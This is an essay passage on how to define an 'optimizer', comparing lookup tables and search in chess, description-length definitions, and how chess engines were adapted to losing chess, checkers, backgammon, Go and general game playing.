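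The opening book could in principle grow to cover the whole game. Shannon considered a "dictionary" with the correct move for every possible position, but rejected it because it would need roughly 10^43 entries. In the lecture slides *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, Hsu (2013) adds that this count includes impossible arrangements and leaves out positions with promoted pawns, but agrees that the method is impractical except for small endgames.

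Suppose it were practical to put every position in the book. We start with an engine that always plays the same move in the same position, where a "position" includes everything that affects the choice, such as whether castling is still allowed. We record its move for one position, so the engine now looks up that move instead of searching for it, but plays exactly as before. We then add the other positions one at a time until the book contains them all. The finished machine never searches, but it wins and loses the same games as the original engine.

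By outcome-based definitions, the lookup table is as much an optimizer as the search program it replaced. The results are the same, so Yudkowsky's measure gives the same number of bits. "It tries to give checkmate" is still a far shorter description than a list of 10^43 entries. In Flint's terms, the machine reaches checkmate from the same basin as before, and it can carry on if somebody rearranges the pieces, because the new position is in the table too. It also tolerates some damage better, since a wrong entry spoils its play in one position, while an error in the search code could spoil it everywhere.

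Under the search-based definition, the machine is no longer an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues state that a model which stores a separate output for each input "will never be a mesa-optimizer". They would presumably class the chess table with the bottle cap, as something an optimizer produced. In Millidge's terms, the optimization has become fully amortized. This seems the most informative description, because it includes both the fact that optimization took place and when it did. It also agrees with Tim's remark about checkers, that having a solution doesn't rule out optimization having gone into it.

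The search-based verdict is awkward because no single entry turned a searching machine into one that doesn't search, so any cut-off will be arbitrary if the property is all or nothing. The verdict also depends on whether the table stores values or moves. Shannon described a machine with an exact value for every position: +1 for won, 0 for drawn and −1 for lost. At each turn, it looks at the positions its legal moves lead to and picks a move with the highest value. It compares about 30 options according to an explicit score, so the definition, read literally, includes it. But someone could write down all its choices in a table of moves, and a machine that used that table would play identically without counting as an optimizer.

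Few people would think that comparing 30 stored numbers makes such a difference. Barnett does not count a single comparison at the end of a network's calculations as real optimization, and Ruoss and colleagues describe their program as using no explicit search, although it too picks the highest of about 30 estimates. It seems better to treat search as a matter of degree, measured by how much of the work of finding a good move happens after the position arises. An ordinary engine does a great deal then, Shannon's value machine almost none, and the table of moves none.

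Hubinger's main reason for looking inside a system is that the mechanism should tell us what the system will do in new situations. This reason also fails for a complete table of chess, because there are no new situations within the game. It still applies to any table that someone could build, because that table would lack some positions and its owner would need to know what the system does when it reaches one.

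### A game that rules of thumb cannot play

A table on that scale is impossible, but the network of Ruoss and colleagues shows that heuristics can replace much of the search in chess. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in their paper that a network might have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. A commenter on the online version disagreed, arguing that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance given a large enough network, which in the extreme could become a lookup table. Hubinger and colleagues then added a footnote limiting their claim to reasonable amounts of computation.

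Another commenter proposed a game as a counterexample. It starts with an empty string, and two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to the end. After each turn, the string is replaced by its SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits, and changing one letter changes the result completely. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1.

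No known heuristic helps in this game. In chess, being a queen ahead usually leads to a win, but here no visible feature of the string after five turns has any known connection with the first bit after ten. Search is still easy, because ten turns with two choices each lead to only 1,024 final strings. A program can work through the whole tree with 2,046 hashes in a fraction of a second.

A table would also be easy to make for this version, since it has only 1,023 points where a player has to choose. The commenter therefore added a one-player version that starts from a random string. If that string can be any 256-bit sequence, there are about 10^77 possible starts, far more than Shannon's count of chess positions. A player who picks letters at random wins half the time. A program that tries sequences of ten letters until one works needs about two attempts on average.

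The first commenter replied that they had meant the claim about heuristics to apply to "realistic" tasks, though they couldn't define these. They later wondered whether a network might learn to play the one-player game with some accuracy. This seems unlikely, because cryptographers design hash functions to have no patterns that would help a network.

At the other extreme are games where a simple rule makes search unnecessary. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and Shannon explains that you can tell who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, which gives two ones in every column, so the player about to move is losing. Chess lies between Nim and the hash game. Its rules of thumb are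 good enough for a program to play at grandmaster level without explicit search, but the strongest programs still search. You therefore can't tell from a strong result in chess how the player found its moves, whereas a program that reliably wins the one-player hash game from random starts is almost certainly searching.

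## What does the description-length definition require, and does a chess engine meet it?

The definition that started the dispute depends on how much a system would help someone describe other successful systems, not on what the system achieves or whether it searches. The first wording compared this help with the work of "optimizing that function from scratch", and a commenter worried that using "optimizing" to define "optimizer" was circular. The author corrected the post and later found a new mistake in the correction.

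The follow-up post, *a new definition of optimizer*, gives the version the author had intended. A system is an optimizer if it meets three conditions:

- It scores unusually highly on some objective function.
- For a very wide variety of other objective functions, some reasonably concrete change would turn it into a system that scores unusually highly on that function instead.
- A description of the change is significantly shorter than a description, from scratch, of a system that scores unusually highly on that function.

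"Unusually highly" means that few things one might come across would score as well, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of hitting a small target. "From scratch" means without referring to any other system.

The author wanted a narrower class of optimizers than Flint's. The author argues that under Flint's definition, a rocket is an optimizer for having no fuel left, and a starving animal is an optimizer for low body fat because it grows thin whatever its starting weight, even though it is desperately looking for food.

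### The saving as a proportion

The *description length* of a thing is the length of its shortest full specification in some fixed language, usually the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Mathematicians also call it Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the people who introduced it in the 1960s.

Let K(g) be the length of the shortest description of any system that scores highly on the objective g. Let K(g | S) be the length of the shortest such description when it may refer to the system S, whose own length doesn't count. The author gives no formula, but we can write the comparison as

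saving = [K(g) − K(g | S)] ÷ K(g).

A saving of zero means S does not help, and a saving close to 1 means S contains nearly everything needed.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet uses almost the same ratio to measure a system's "priors", the share of a task's shortest solution that the system contains before any practice. Priors count against a system in Chollet's measure of intelligence, because a program that starts with most of the solution has shown little ability to learn. Under the LessWrong definition, a large share counts in the system's favour, as long as this holds for many different tasks.

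Chollet also notes that such a ratio barely penalizes a system for knowledge that is irrelevant to the task. The only penalty is for the extra description needed to locate the relevant part. The opening book and king-safety rules in the commenter's chess program don't help with checkers, but they hardly count against it, because a description can refer to lines 2,000 to 2,500 of the engine and ignore the rest. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much the engine contains that is useful for checkers.

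### Toasters and brilliant rocks

A full description of a machine that is extremely good at making as many paperclips as possible would have to cover how it gets wire, plans and deals with obstacles. Referring to a toaster might save describing a heating coil and a timer, which are a tiny part of the whole. A toaster would shorten the description of a machine for browning muffins much more, but the definition requires help with a very wide variety of objectives.

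Without the word "concrete", almost anything would meet the definition. "This rock, but brilliant at making paperclips" is a short description of a change, and the result would score very highly. The author rules out such descriptions, and the formula excludes them automatically because a program has to print the whole system, so it must spell out what the brilliance consists of. Even if vague descriptions were allowed, the rock wouldn't meet the definition as long as they were also allowed for systems built from scratch, because "something brilliant at making paperclips" is shorter and doesn't mention the rock.

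The demand for concreteness is also a problem for the post's own example, humans. According to the post, humans qualify because one can describe a change to a person's psychology that makes them obsessed with paperclips. But nobody knows which changes to a brain would do that, so "a human, but obsessed with paperclips" is also an incomplete description. A better argument is that most people will make paperclips for money, so a page of instructions and an offer of payment would completely describe the change.

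### How much does a chess engine save?

Here is an example with invented numbers. A good checkers program takes 5,000 lines of code from scratch. Someone who can refer to a chess engine still has to write 4,500 of them. Someone who can refer to a general game-playing system has to supply only the rules of checkers, which take 300 lines.

| What the description may refer to | Lines still needed | Saving |
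|---|---|---|
| A toaster | 5,000 | 0% |
| A chess engine | 4,500 | 10% |
| A general game-playing system | 300 | 94% |

The general system clearly meets the definition, and the toaster clearly doesn't. Whether the chess engine does depends on how much shorter counts as "significantly shorter", and the author doesn't give a figure.

*Software Libraries and Their Reuse* (Veldhuizen, 2005) makes the same comparison for ordinary programs, studying how much shorter a program becomes when its programmer can use a library of ready-made components. Veldhuizen cites a recommendation to take up to 85% of a program's code from libraries. A library for drawing windows and reading files may therefore save far more on a typical program than a chess engine would save on checkers, although the library doesn't optimize anything. So a large saving can't be enough on its own to make something an optimizer.

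Veldhuizen also argues that how much a library can shorten programs depends on the field. When the programs in a field vary a lot, they have little in common that a library could supply. A number H between 0 and 1 measures this variety, and on average a library can supply at most a fraction 1 − H of a program. In a field where H is 0.8, no library could shorten programs by more than 20% on average. A threshold of 50% would exclude almost everything in that field, while a threshold of 10% might be too easy to meet in a field where most programs are alike. A single threshold for all objectives would therefore be hard to justify.

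The author replied to the commenter that the chess engine need not convert easily and only has to help. If any help is enough, nearly everything is an optimizer, since even a toaster's timer would help a little in describing other machines. If the help has to be significant, the answer depends on the size of the reusable part, and the core of a search is short. Plaat's plain minimax takes fewer than twenty lines, which is less than 0.4% of the 5,000-line checkers program. The 10% saving in the example already assumes that many of the engine's shortcuts also work in checkers.

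The commenter, however, complained that such a program is not *easy* to change, and ease is different from length. Veldhuizen treats a program's size as only a rough lower bound on the effort of writing it, and warns against confusing the two. Five hundred lines of well-tested search code might save a programmer months. A three-line change could also be very hard to find, but the description-length definition measures only its length.

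### Very small engines

The 5,000 lines in the example are realistic for a program that someone might write, but K(g) is the length of the shortest program that does the job. For chess, that program can be surprisingly short. *Sunfish*, an open-source engine written in Python, has 131 lines, not counting comments and blank space. It fits in 2,953 bytes and has a rating above 2000 on Lichess. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* reports on a competition for engines of at most 4,096 bytes, in which the two best had ratings above 3000.

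A chess engine can save a much larger share of the description when the baseline is shorter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shortest decent checkers program has 130 lines, and that 40 of them are search code a chess engine could supply. The saving is then 31% instead of 10%. If the goal is a champion, the description may need far more knowledge about checkers, which would reduce the engine's share again. Whether the engine meets the definition could therefore depend on whether the target is a decent checkers player or a champion. Chollet calls the level of skill that counts as solving a task "subjective", and the threshold for "unusually highly" is subjective too.

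The choice of language also matters. The 131 lines of *Sunfish* don't include Python itself. In a language with a built-in command for searching game trees, the checkers program wouldn't need its own search code, so reusing the chess engine would barely shorten it. Changing the language provably alters description lengths by no more than a constant, roughly the size of a program that translates one language into the other. For descriptions of millions of bytes the constant hardly matters, but for one of 3,000 bytes it could be larger than the description.

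There is also no general method for finding the shortest description, so no one can be sure of having found it. The tiny engines show only that a few thousand bytes are enough.

### Why the definition needs a limit on time

The original definition sets no time limit, and without one it gives the wrong result. A checkers program with unlimited time doesn't need heuristics, because it can follow every line of play to the end with plain minimax. If the rules take 300 lines and the search takes 20, a perfect player takes 320 lines. A chess engine could save at most the 20 lines of search, or 6%. But the general game-playing system also saves only 6%, because the rules still have to be written. With unlimited time, a short brute-force program can play any finite game perfectly, so no system can make the program much shorter, however general it is.

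A *time-bounded description length* counts only programs that finish soon enough. Kolmogorov announced a plan to study this quantity but never published anything more on it, according to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023). The definition in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) is, in words,

Kᵗ(x | y) = the length of the shortest program that, given y, prints x within t steps.

This doesn't exclude the brute-force player, because the limit applies to printing the player's code, not to running it. A program can print the 320 lines instantly, even if the player they describe would need longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. To exclude that player, the objective has to give credit only for moves made within a time limit.

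The limit on printing is still necessary even with a clock, because a short program could generate every possible checkers player of up to 3,000 bytes, let them all play each other under the clock, and print the winner. The program would contain little more than the rules and the code for running a tournament. It would never finish in practice, but ordinary description length doesn't count running time. The definition therefore needs one limit on how long the system takes to act and another on how long the program takes to print the system.

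The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that takes running time into account instead of setting a limit in advance. It adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps a program runs to the length of the program. A year of computing at a billion steps per second adds only 55 bits, or about seven bytes. The tournament would have around 2^24,000 entrants, so it would add at least 24,000 bits, or 3,000 bytes, which is as much as writing out the winning program in full. Levin's measure therefore removes the benefit of trying every program, but still allows short descriptions that take a long time to unpack.

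Time limits also affect how much one system helps describe another. Without them, a chess engine and a particular checkers program shorten each other's descriptions by about the same number of bits. These savings measure what the two programs have in common, regardless of how well either plays. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* cites a 1993 result by Longpré and Mocas that this symmetry fails under time limits if *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The paper also points out that running times depend on the type of computer and that there is no "right" type, so a time-bounded definition depends even more on the choice of computer than the original does.

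### Dropping the requirement to score highly

In the second post, the author removed the condition that an optimizer must score unusually highly on something, because optimizers can fail badly. Someone who orchestrates a war to make things better may make them much worse, but was still trying to optimize. The author wasn't sure the change was necessary, because such a person might still do well at some intermediate goal, but preferred the simpler definition.

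After this change, weak chess engines like the one that looks one move ahead and gives away its queen are no longer at a disadvantage, because only an engine's usefulness for describing other systems counts.

But without the condition, the definition seems to count an algorithms textbook as an optimizer. The textbook would shorten the descriptions of systems for planning routes, scheduling trains and playing games. The original definition could exclude it because the textbook doesn't do any of these things itself. The shortened definition also no longer connects a system with any particular objective. It can classify the starving animal as an optimizer because changes to its brain could make it pursue other things, but it doesn't identify food as what the animal is pursuing.

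### An optimizer that nobody could redirect

The post's main argument for the definition is that every optimizer must implement some optimization algorithm, which can be redirected by changing what is in effect its objective function. This assumes that the objective can be separated from the rest of the algorithm. The post considers an "obfuscated" optimizer, in which the two are so entangled that any short change to the objective would break the mechanism. A chess program like this might play very well, but it would have no separate search component that someone could reuse for checkers.

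The author couldn't think of a way to build an entangled optimizer, meaning one that is hard to redirect, but proposed a remedy in case somebody did. The remedy is to count a system as an optimizer if its shortest description is as the product of a process for making an entangled optimizer. The shortest description of an entangled optimizer would probably take this form. The process would itself be an optimizer. It might be entangled too, in which case its own shortest description would refer to another process behind it, but the author thinks the chain must end with an optimizer that isn't entangled.

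The author calls this a little ad hoc. It is also circular, because it uses the phrase "entangled optimizer" to define "optimizer", so one has to know that the entangled system is an optimizer before applying the definition. It covers only systems whose makers wanted them to be hard to redirect, but a programmer could produce an entangled chess program by accident, through years of careless shortcuts. And the indirect description may take a very long time to unpack, since it has to rerun the process that made the system. A strict limit on printing time would rule it out, while the term Levin adds for running time would usually be small.

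### A giant collection of special methods

Another difficult case is an enormous system that contains a separate method for every objective anyone can think of, and a part that picks the right one. No method is useful for any other objective, yet the collection achieves almost the highest possible saving. If it holds 1,000 methods, ten bits are enough to specify one of them.

The author suggests excluding systems that are just a group of such parts, but doubts that the exclusion matters. A system with so many abilities could be very powerful and dangerous, and the main reason for having a definition is to find such systems.

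Later work on lookup tables suggests that limiting the collection's length is a simpler way to exclude it. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood calculates the minimum size of a table that stores every input with its output. Common entries get shorter codes than rare ones. The best code for an entry that appears n times in a table of N entries has log₂(N/n) bits.

For example, a table that lists 3,000 chess positions and a move for each has 6,000 entries. Each position appears once, so encoding it takes log₂ 6,000, or about 12.5 bits. The positions alone need more than 37,000 bits, but a 4,096-byte engine has only 32,768. If that engine plays sensibly in all 3,000 positions, it can't be a table of this kind. A commenter objected that a table could save space by converting each position into a short index instead of storing it, and Harwood accepted that a safer limit would depend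 on the number of different outputs.

The same reasoning applies to a collection of methods, because it grows with every objective it covers and a single general method does not. Alex Altair uses a length limit for a similar purpose in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), which asks when agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal structure. Altair adds that the limit must not be too strict, because no very short program performs well.

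A length limit would exclude the giant collection, but if it applied to the whole engine, it might also exclude a chess engine with a huge opening book. The book is the kind of stored, single-purpose material the limit is meant to exclude. To avoid this, the limit would have to apply only to the part that searches, which requires looking inside the program.

### "For a reason that generalizes"

After all these repairs, the author found the definition worryingly complicated and offered an informal one instead. Under it, a system counts if it does well by some objective "for a reason that generalizes", meaning that people can extend the explanation of its success to create or understand systems that do well on a very wide variety of other objectives.

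This wording restores the requirement to perform well, which the same post had just dropped so that an optimizer that fails at everything would still count. Restoring it excludes the textbook again, but it also excludes that optimizer.

A chess engine fits the new wording better than it fits the formula. It wins partly because it compares the consequences of its moves and chooses the one with the best result. That explanation also applies to planning a route or designing a bridge, even though alpha-beta code would be nearly useless for either. The engine also wins because its evaluation function encodes a great deal about pawns and kings, which doesn't generalize. Which reason explains a win depends on the program it is compared with. It beats a program that has the same evaluation function but doesn't search because it looks ahead, and it beats one with the same search but a poor evaluation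 function because it has more chess knowledge built in.

The wording also has to count only reasons that explain how the system works. A complete table of chess moves plays well because somebody worked out the best move for every position, and one could make a table for checkers the same way, but this only explains how the table came to exist. If that kind of explanation counted, a bottle cap would qualify too, since it works well because an engineer compared different designs.

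The author outlines two ways to formalize the idea. One is to create a formal language for explaining why systems work, then show that a "reasonably simple" translation turns the explanation of one system into explanations of many others. It would be natural to measure simplicity by the length of the translation, but that would bring back the questions about language and thresholds.

The other is an experiment. The experimenter takes an intelligent system that couldn't have invented the candidate by itself, explains to it how the candidate works, and asks it to build optimizers for other objectives. If the system succeeds, the candidate was an optimizer.

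The result would depend heavily on what the pupil already knows. A pupil that had never heard of searching ahead could learn the idea from a chess engine and use it for checkers or for planning a journey. If the pupil already knew how to search, it would learn only about chess. It might still build all the other optimizers, but not because of the explanation. The experiment therefore needs a control, in which a similar pupil attempts the same tasks without the explanation. Even with that control, the chess engine would pass with some pupils and fail with others.

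### The drone that acts on reflex

The author used the alien drone that takes over worlds by reflex to argue that the label matters little. Its reactions wouldn't help anyone describe a system with a different purpose, so a search for optimizers would miss it. A direct search for dangerous systems wouldn't rely on the definition, so any loopholes in it would do no harm.

The drone may be less of an exception than the author supposes. By Harwood's argument, a drone that stored a separate reaction for every situation on every world would have to be enormous. A drone of manageable size would need reactions that work across many situations its builders had never listed. Whatever made that possible might well help describe other systems, in which case the drone would be an optimizer.

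## How much of a chess engine survives a change of goal or of game?

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls the ease of redirecting an optimizing system its *retargetability*. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while it remains an optimizing system. Flint's example is a robot that moves a vase to a certain spot. Changing a few of its memory cells can make it move the vase somewhere else. No such change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different place. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the same genes in all its cells at once.

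The robot's new task needs the same skills as the old one, since the room and the vase haven't changed. The equivalent in chess is a *change of goal*, where the rules stay the same but the engine has to reach a different result. The LessWrong commenter had in mind a *change of game*, where the rules change too, which would be more like having the robot repair watches.

### Telling an engine to lose

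Suppose someone wants a chess engine to get itself checkmated. The move generator and minimax can stay as they are. The programmer only has to put a minus sign in front of the score for a finished game, so that being checkmated counts as +1 and giving checkmate as −1. This seems to make the engine as retargetable as the robot.

But the search usually stops before the end of the game and relies on the evaluation function, which still awards 900 points for a queen. If the programmer reverses the evaluation too, the engine will give its pieces away. This works against an opponent who wants to win, but moving at random would also work.

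Losing on purpose becomes difficult when the opponent doesn't want to win either. Ordinary chess doesn't require players to capture, so the opponent can leave an offered queen alone. Composers of chess problems call the task of forcing an unwilling opponent to give checkmate a *selfmate*. They usually give the side that wants to be mated a large advantage in pieces, because it takes strong pieces to leave the opponent no other move. An engine with a reversed evaluation function would throw those pieces away, so it needs a new way to estimate which positions are good.

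The stored knowledge has the same problem. An opening book leads to positions that are good for winning. An endgame table lists king and queen against king as a win for the side with the queen. Reversing the table would make it a win for the lone king, but if both players are trying to lose, the result is normally a draw, because the lone king can't give checkmate and the player with the queen can avoid giving it.

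Some search shortcuts also assume the original goal. Apple's *Sample rcfile for Sjeng 11.x*, a settings file for a chess program that Apple used on the Mac, describes a pruning rule that avoids positions where the program is "materially lost", or searches them less deeply. With ordinary piece values, this rule would skip or cut short many of the lines that an engine trying to lose its pieces has to examine.

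One can also redirect an engine without editing it. WorstFish, a program on the website Lichess, has Stockfish 14 evaluate every legal move for up to a tenth of a second and then plays the worst one. Its author challenges people to lose to it. Stockfish's analysis of each move still assumes that both sides will play to win afterwards, so WorstFish may allow a checkmate that its opponent has no intention of giving. In one Lichess game, it drew by repetition with a player rated 1154.

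### How programmers made engines for losing chess

Losing chess, also known as suicide chess, giveaway or antichess, is an established game in which each player tries to get rid of all their pieces. Haworth's *Losing Chess Information* lists several versions of the rules, which differ mainly in how they treat stalemate and the king. In all of them, a player who can capture must do so. Losing chess therefore changes the rules as well as the goal, although it keeps the board and nearly all the moves.

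In the computer-chess forum thread *Most common chess variant?*, Evert supposed that making the piece values negative would be enough to adapt an engine to losing chess. Another participant, syzygy, replied that this had worked for a few days after the Free Internet Chess Server introduced the game, but would now make an engine "lose miserably". Mobility matters most in losing chess, so having more pieces is usually better. Evert guessed that a player with more options can more easily force the opponent into a long series of captures.

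The program Sjeng, written mainly by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, shows what a serious conversion involves. It began as a program for crazyhouse and bughouse, in which captured pieces return to the board, and later added ordinary chess and two losing games. In suicide, the king is an ordinary piece that the opponent can capture. In losers, the king keeps its usual role, and a player wins either by losing everything else or by being checkmated. The source code in Debian's *eval.c* gives these piece values:

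| Piece | Ordinary chess | Losers | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 100 | 80 | 15 |
| Knight | 310 | 320 | 150 |
| Bishop | 325 | 270 | 0 |
| Rook | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Queen | 900 | 400 | 50 |
| King | 4,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

None of the piece values for suicide chess is negative, even though the aim is to lose the pieces. The king, whose loss would mean losing the game in standard chess, becomes the most valuable ordinary piece. The queen falls from nearly three times a knight's value to a third of it.

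In *leval.c*, the file that evaluates positions in losers, Pascutto needs only two lines for the new goal, which give the highest possible score to a side that has nothing left but its king. The rest of the file's 427 lines estimate which side is likely to get there first. They reward pieces with free squares to move to and pawns close to promotion, though a side with no pawns gets a bonus of 200. They generally count extra material as an advantage, but in some positions a lead of more than 900 points starts to count for less as it grows. So for most of the game, the evaluation function treats having pieces as good, even though the objective is to lose them.

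By comparison, the file for ordinary chess, Debian's *neval.c*, has 1,805 lines, and the whole program has about 13,400 lines of C. The new evaluation file for losers is about 3% as long as the program. By the savings formula, a losing-chess program that could refer to the rest of Sjeng would need only a very short description.

Pascutto also changed the search. According to the version history that Apple published with the code, suicide chess was added in version 7.4, in 2000, followed by an opening book for it and adjustments to its evaluation. Version 8.0 introduced a new suicide mode with "no more alpha-beta". Later versions fixed a bug that allowed illegal castling and added endgame tables for suicide, which take about an hour to generate, according to the Sjeng manual.

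In the losing games, Sjeng uses *proof-number search*, which looks for a forced win instead of estimating who is ahead. For each position, it tracks the smallest number of unexamined positions it would have to prove won to prove that position won. It next searches the line where this number is lowest. A proof has to cover every reply the opponent could make, so a move that leaves the opponent only one legal capture adds one reply to the proof, compared with 30 for a move that allows 30 replies. The method therefore follows sequences of forced captures very deeply, which suits losing chess.

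Proof-number search is also much easier to retarget than alpha-beta with an evaluation function, because it works from won and lost positions and needs no estimate of how good a position is for the new goal. DragonFly BSD's copy of Sjeng has separate tests for ordinary chess, suicide and losers within the same search, so this part of the engine is similar to Flint's robot.

According to its website, the converted Sjeng beat all but the very best people at both losing games and easily beat non-specialized programs. Mark Watkins later solved losing chess using proof-number search and endgame tables. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Losing Chess*, he completed the proof in October 2016, and White wins by first moving the king's pawn one square forward.

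According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the closed-source version of Sjeng released in 2002 no longer played the variants, and it developed into the commercial chess engine Deep Sjeng.

### Checkers keeps the search

Changing the game to checkers makes every piece value and every stored position useless, but alpha-beta search still works. Jonathan Schaeffer wrote a chess program, Phoenix, before he started on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. Chinook used the search methods of chess programs, including iterative deepening and transposition tables. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), Schaeffer singled out iterative deepening as an idea from chess that applied to other kinds of search.

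Besides its own move generator and tables, Chinook needed an evaluation function for features that don't exist in chess, such as trapped kings and "runaway" checkers, which have a clear path to the far side of the board. It also had to drop some shortcuts that look general, such as null-move pruning, because in checkers the obligation to move often loses the game.

Even the method for setting the weights did not carry over. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, had its weights tuned automatically to prefer the moves of strong human players. Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried the same approach for Chinook in 1990. Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* reports that nothing they tried did as well as the weights they had set by hand. The method didn't refer to chess pieces, so searching the code for chess terms would not have predicted this failure.

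### Backgammon needs an average over dice

In backgammon, a player doesn't know which moves will be available next turn, because they depend on the dice. The engine therefore has to insert a new kind of step into the search, between the two players' turns, where it averages over the possible rolls:

value = Σ (probability of the roll × value of the best move after it).

When the opponent is about to roll, the engine uses the opponent's best move in the same way. Two dice give 21 different rolls. Each of the six doubles has a probability of 1/36, and each of the other fifteen has a probability of 1/18. With about 20 legal moves for each roll, a turn has around 420 continuations, close to Epstein's estimate of 400.

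Averaging also makes the evaluation function harder to design. In chess, minimax only compares scores, so the engine chooses the same move if the scores change but their order doesn't. In backgammon, the distances between scores also matter. Suppose one move leads to a position worth 3 whatever the dice show, while another leads with equal probability to a position worth 1 or one worth 4. The first move is better, because the second averages only 2.5. If the evaluation function gave the last position 10 instead of 4, the order of the three positions would be the same, but the second move would average 5.5 and the engine would choose it.

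Alpha-beta also prunes less in backgammon. In chess, the engine can reject a move once it finds one good reply by the opponent. A backgammon move that turns out badly after one roll may turn out well after the other twenty, so the engine can abandon it early only if even the highest possible scores for the remaining rolls would not make it better than the best move found so far.

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, relied much more on evaluation than on search. According to Epstein, it trained a neural network on millions of games between two copies of itself, then looked only two or three turns ahead during play. In a 1998 exhibition match, it lost to the world champion, Malcolm Davis, by just eight points over 100 games. Tesauro kept the idea of looking ahead and choosing the best result, but a programmer adapting Deep Blue to backgammon would have had to replace almost everything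 else.

### Go defeats it

Alpha-beta search can run on Go without a change in principle, but a player in Go has about 250 legal moves on average, so looking four moves ahead involves about 3.9 billion sequences, compared with about 1.5 million in chess.

A good evaluation function could make up for a shallow search, but nobody knew how to write one for Go. The rules don't distinguish between stones of the same colour, so there are no piece values to start from, as there are in chess. As Epstein explains, a stone's importance depends entirely on the position, and people don't understand well how the thousands of possible features interact. Useful endgame tables are also infeasible, because the board is still large and crowded near the end of the game. Until 2000, a large prize was available for a program that could defeat three of Taiwan's best teenage players, but Go programmers generally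 expected it to expire unclaimed.

The first big improvement in Go programs came in 2006, when programmers started using Monte Carlo tree search. In its basic form, it estimates a position by playing many quick, partly random games from there to the end and averaging the results. Finished Go games are easy to score, so it needs no handwritten evaluation function. DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself, and beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016.

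The post suggested discarding the chess knowledge and keeping the planning algorithm. That works well for checkers. For backgammon, the algorithm needs an extra step and is no longer the main source of strength. For Go, the algorithm would run but play badly, and a different one proved much better.

### Engines with replaceable rules

These difficulties depend partly on how the programmers organized the engine. Fabian Fichter's Fairy-Stockfish started as a modified copy of Stockfish and can play around a hundred chess variants, including shogi and the Chinese game xiangqi. Its code for generating moves takes the board, the pieces and the winning conditions as settings. A user can combine crazyhouse with three-check chess, where a player wins by giving check three times, by writing a few lines in a text file, without changing the search.

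Each new variant still needs a good evaluation. Fairy-Stockfish can estimate the value of an unfamiliar piece from how it moves well enough for reasonable play, but its developers train a separate neural network for each variant to reach full strength. The release notes for *SjaakII 1.4.0*, another multi-variant engine, announce two more variants but describe the support for customizing the evaluation as "rudimentary". Describing the rules of a new game to such an engine is fairly easy compared with describing what makes a position good. Fairy-Stockfish is also limited to games that fit its representation of pieces on a board, so it can't play backgammon or Go.

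Stockfish evaluates positions with a kind of network that Yu Nasu designed for shogi in 2018 and Hisayori Noda adapted for the engine. The network describes a position by pairing the square of a player's king with the square and type of every other piece. For chess, this gives 64 king squares × 64 squares × 10 types of piece, or 40,960 pairs. The first version in Stockfish had 41,024 inputs because 64 unused ones were left over from the shogi code.

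The design suits both games because a move changes only a few of the pairs, so the program can update the network's first layer instead of recalculating it. This makes the network fast enough to use inside an alpha-beta search. The weights were no use for chess, so the Stockfish developers had to train new ones. An evaluation function's contents are specific to one game, but the method of producing them may work in several, which complicates the claim that the evaluation function is the least portable part of an engine.

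### Programs that start from the rules

General game-playing programs are meant for games that their programmers have never seen. On Levinson and colleagues' 1991 panel, David Wilkins had already proposed a tournament that would prevent people from tailoring evaluation functions by hand. Schaeffer complained on the same panel that competition encouraged short-term projects, such as making a move generator 10% faster, rather than research on programs that learn.

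Susan Epstein's program Hoyle could play any two-player board game with a finite board and no hidden information, once it had the rules. It started every game as a novice but had built-in knowledge of what kinds of things are worth learning, such as good openings. Epstein notes that its games were relatively small, the largest having several billion positions. She also explains that champion programs usually play only one game because they depend on knowledge as well as search.

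Since 2005, researchers at Stanford have organized contests in which programs receive the rules of a game in a formal language shortly before play begins. The organizers can scramble the names of the pieces and moves so that a program can't recognize the game. Some early entrants tried to build an evaluation function automatically from the rules. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, used Monte Carlo tree search instead and won in 2007, 2008 and 2012. This method suits the contests because it can evaluate positions by playing random games, which requires only the rules.

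Programs this general used to play much worse than specialized ones. Haworth mentions a commercial package, Zillions of Games, that could play losing chess "out of the box", but according to Sjeng's website, such non-specialized programs were easy to beat.

AlphaZero showed in 2017 that the cost was not inevitable. Silver and colleagues used the same learning method and the same basic network design for chess, shogi and Go. The program started its training for each game with random play. Its network estimates both the value of a position and which moves deserve attention, and Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates instead of random games. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the leading specialized programs:

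| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 | 34 hours |

Critics objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a longer match published in 2018, under conditions closer to those of a championship, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six.

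For each game, people still had to supply the rules, a way to encode positions and moves, and a setting that depended on the typical number of legal moves. Training took only hours because about 5,000 specialized processors were generating the games. DeepMind ended up with three different networks, and the one for chess could not play Go.

Whether AlphaZero is a general optimizer therefore depends on whether the name refers to the learning method or the finished chess player. The method can be applied to a new board game with little work, but the player is about as narrow as Stockfish. The commenter's question is ambiguous in the same way, since "the chess program" could mean the program that plays or everything its developers used to make it.

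### Language models that write the game

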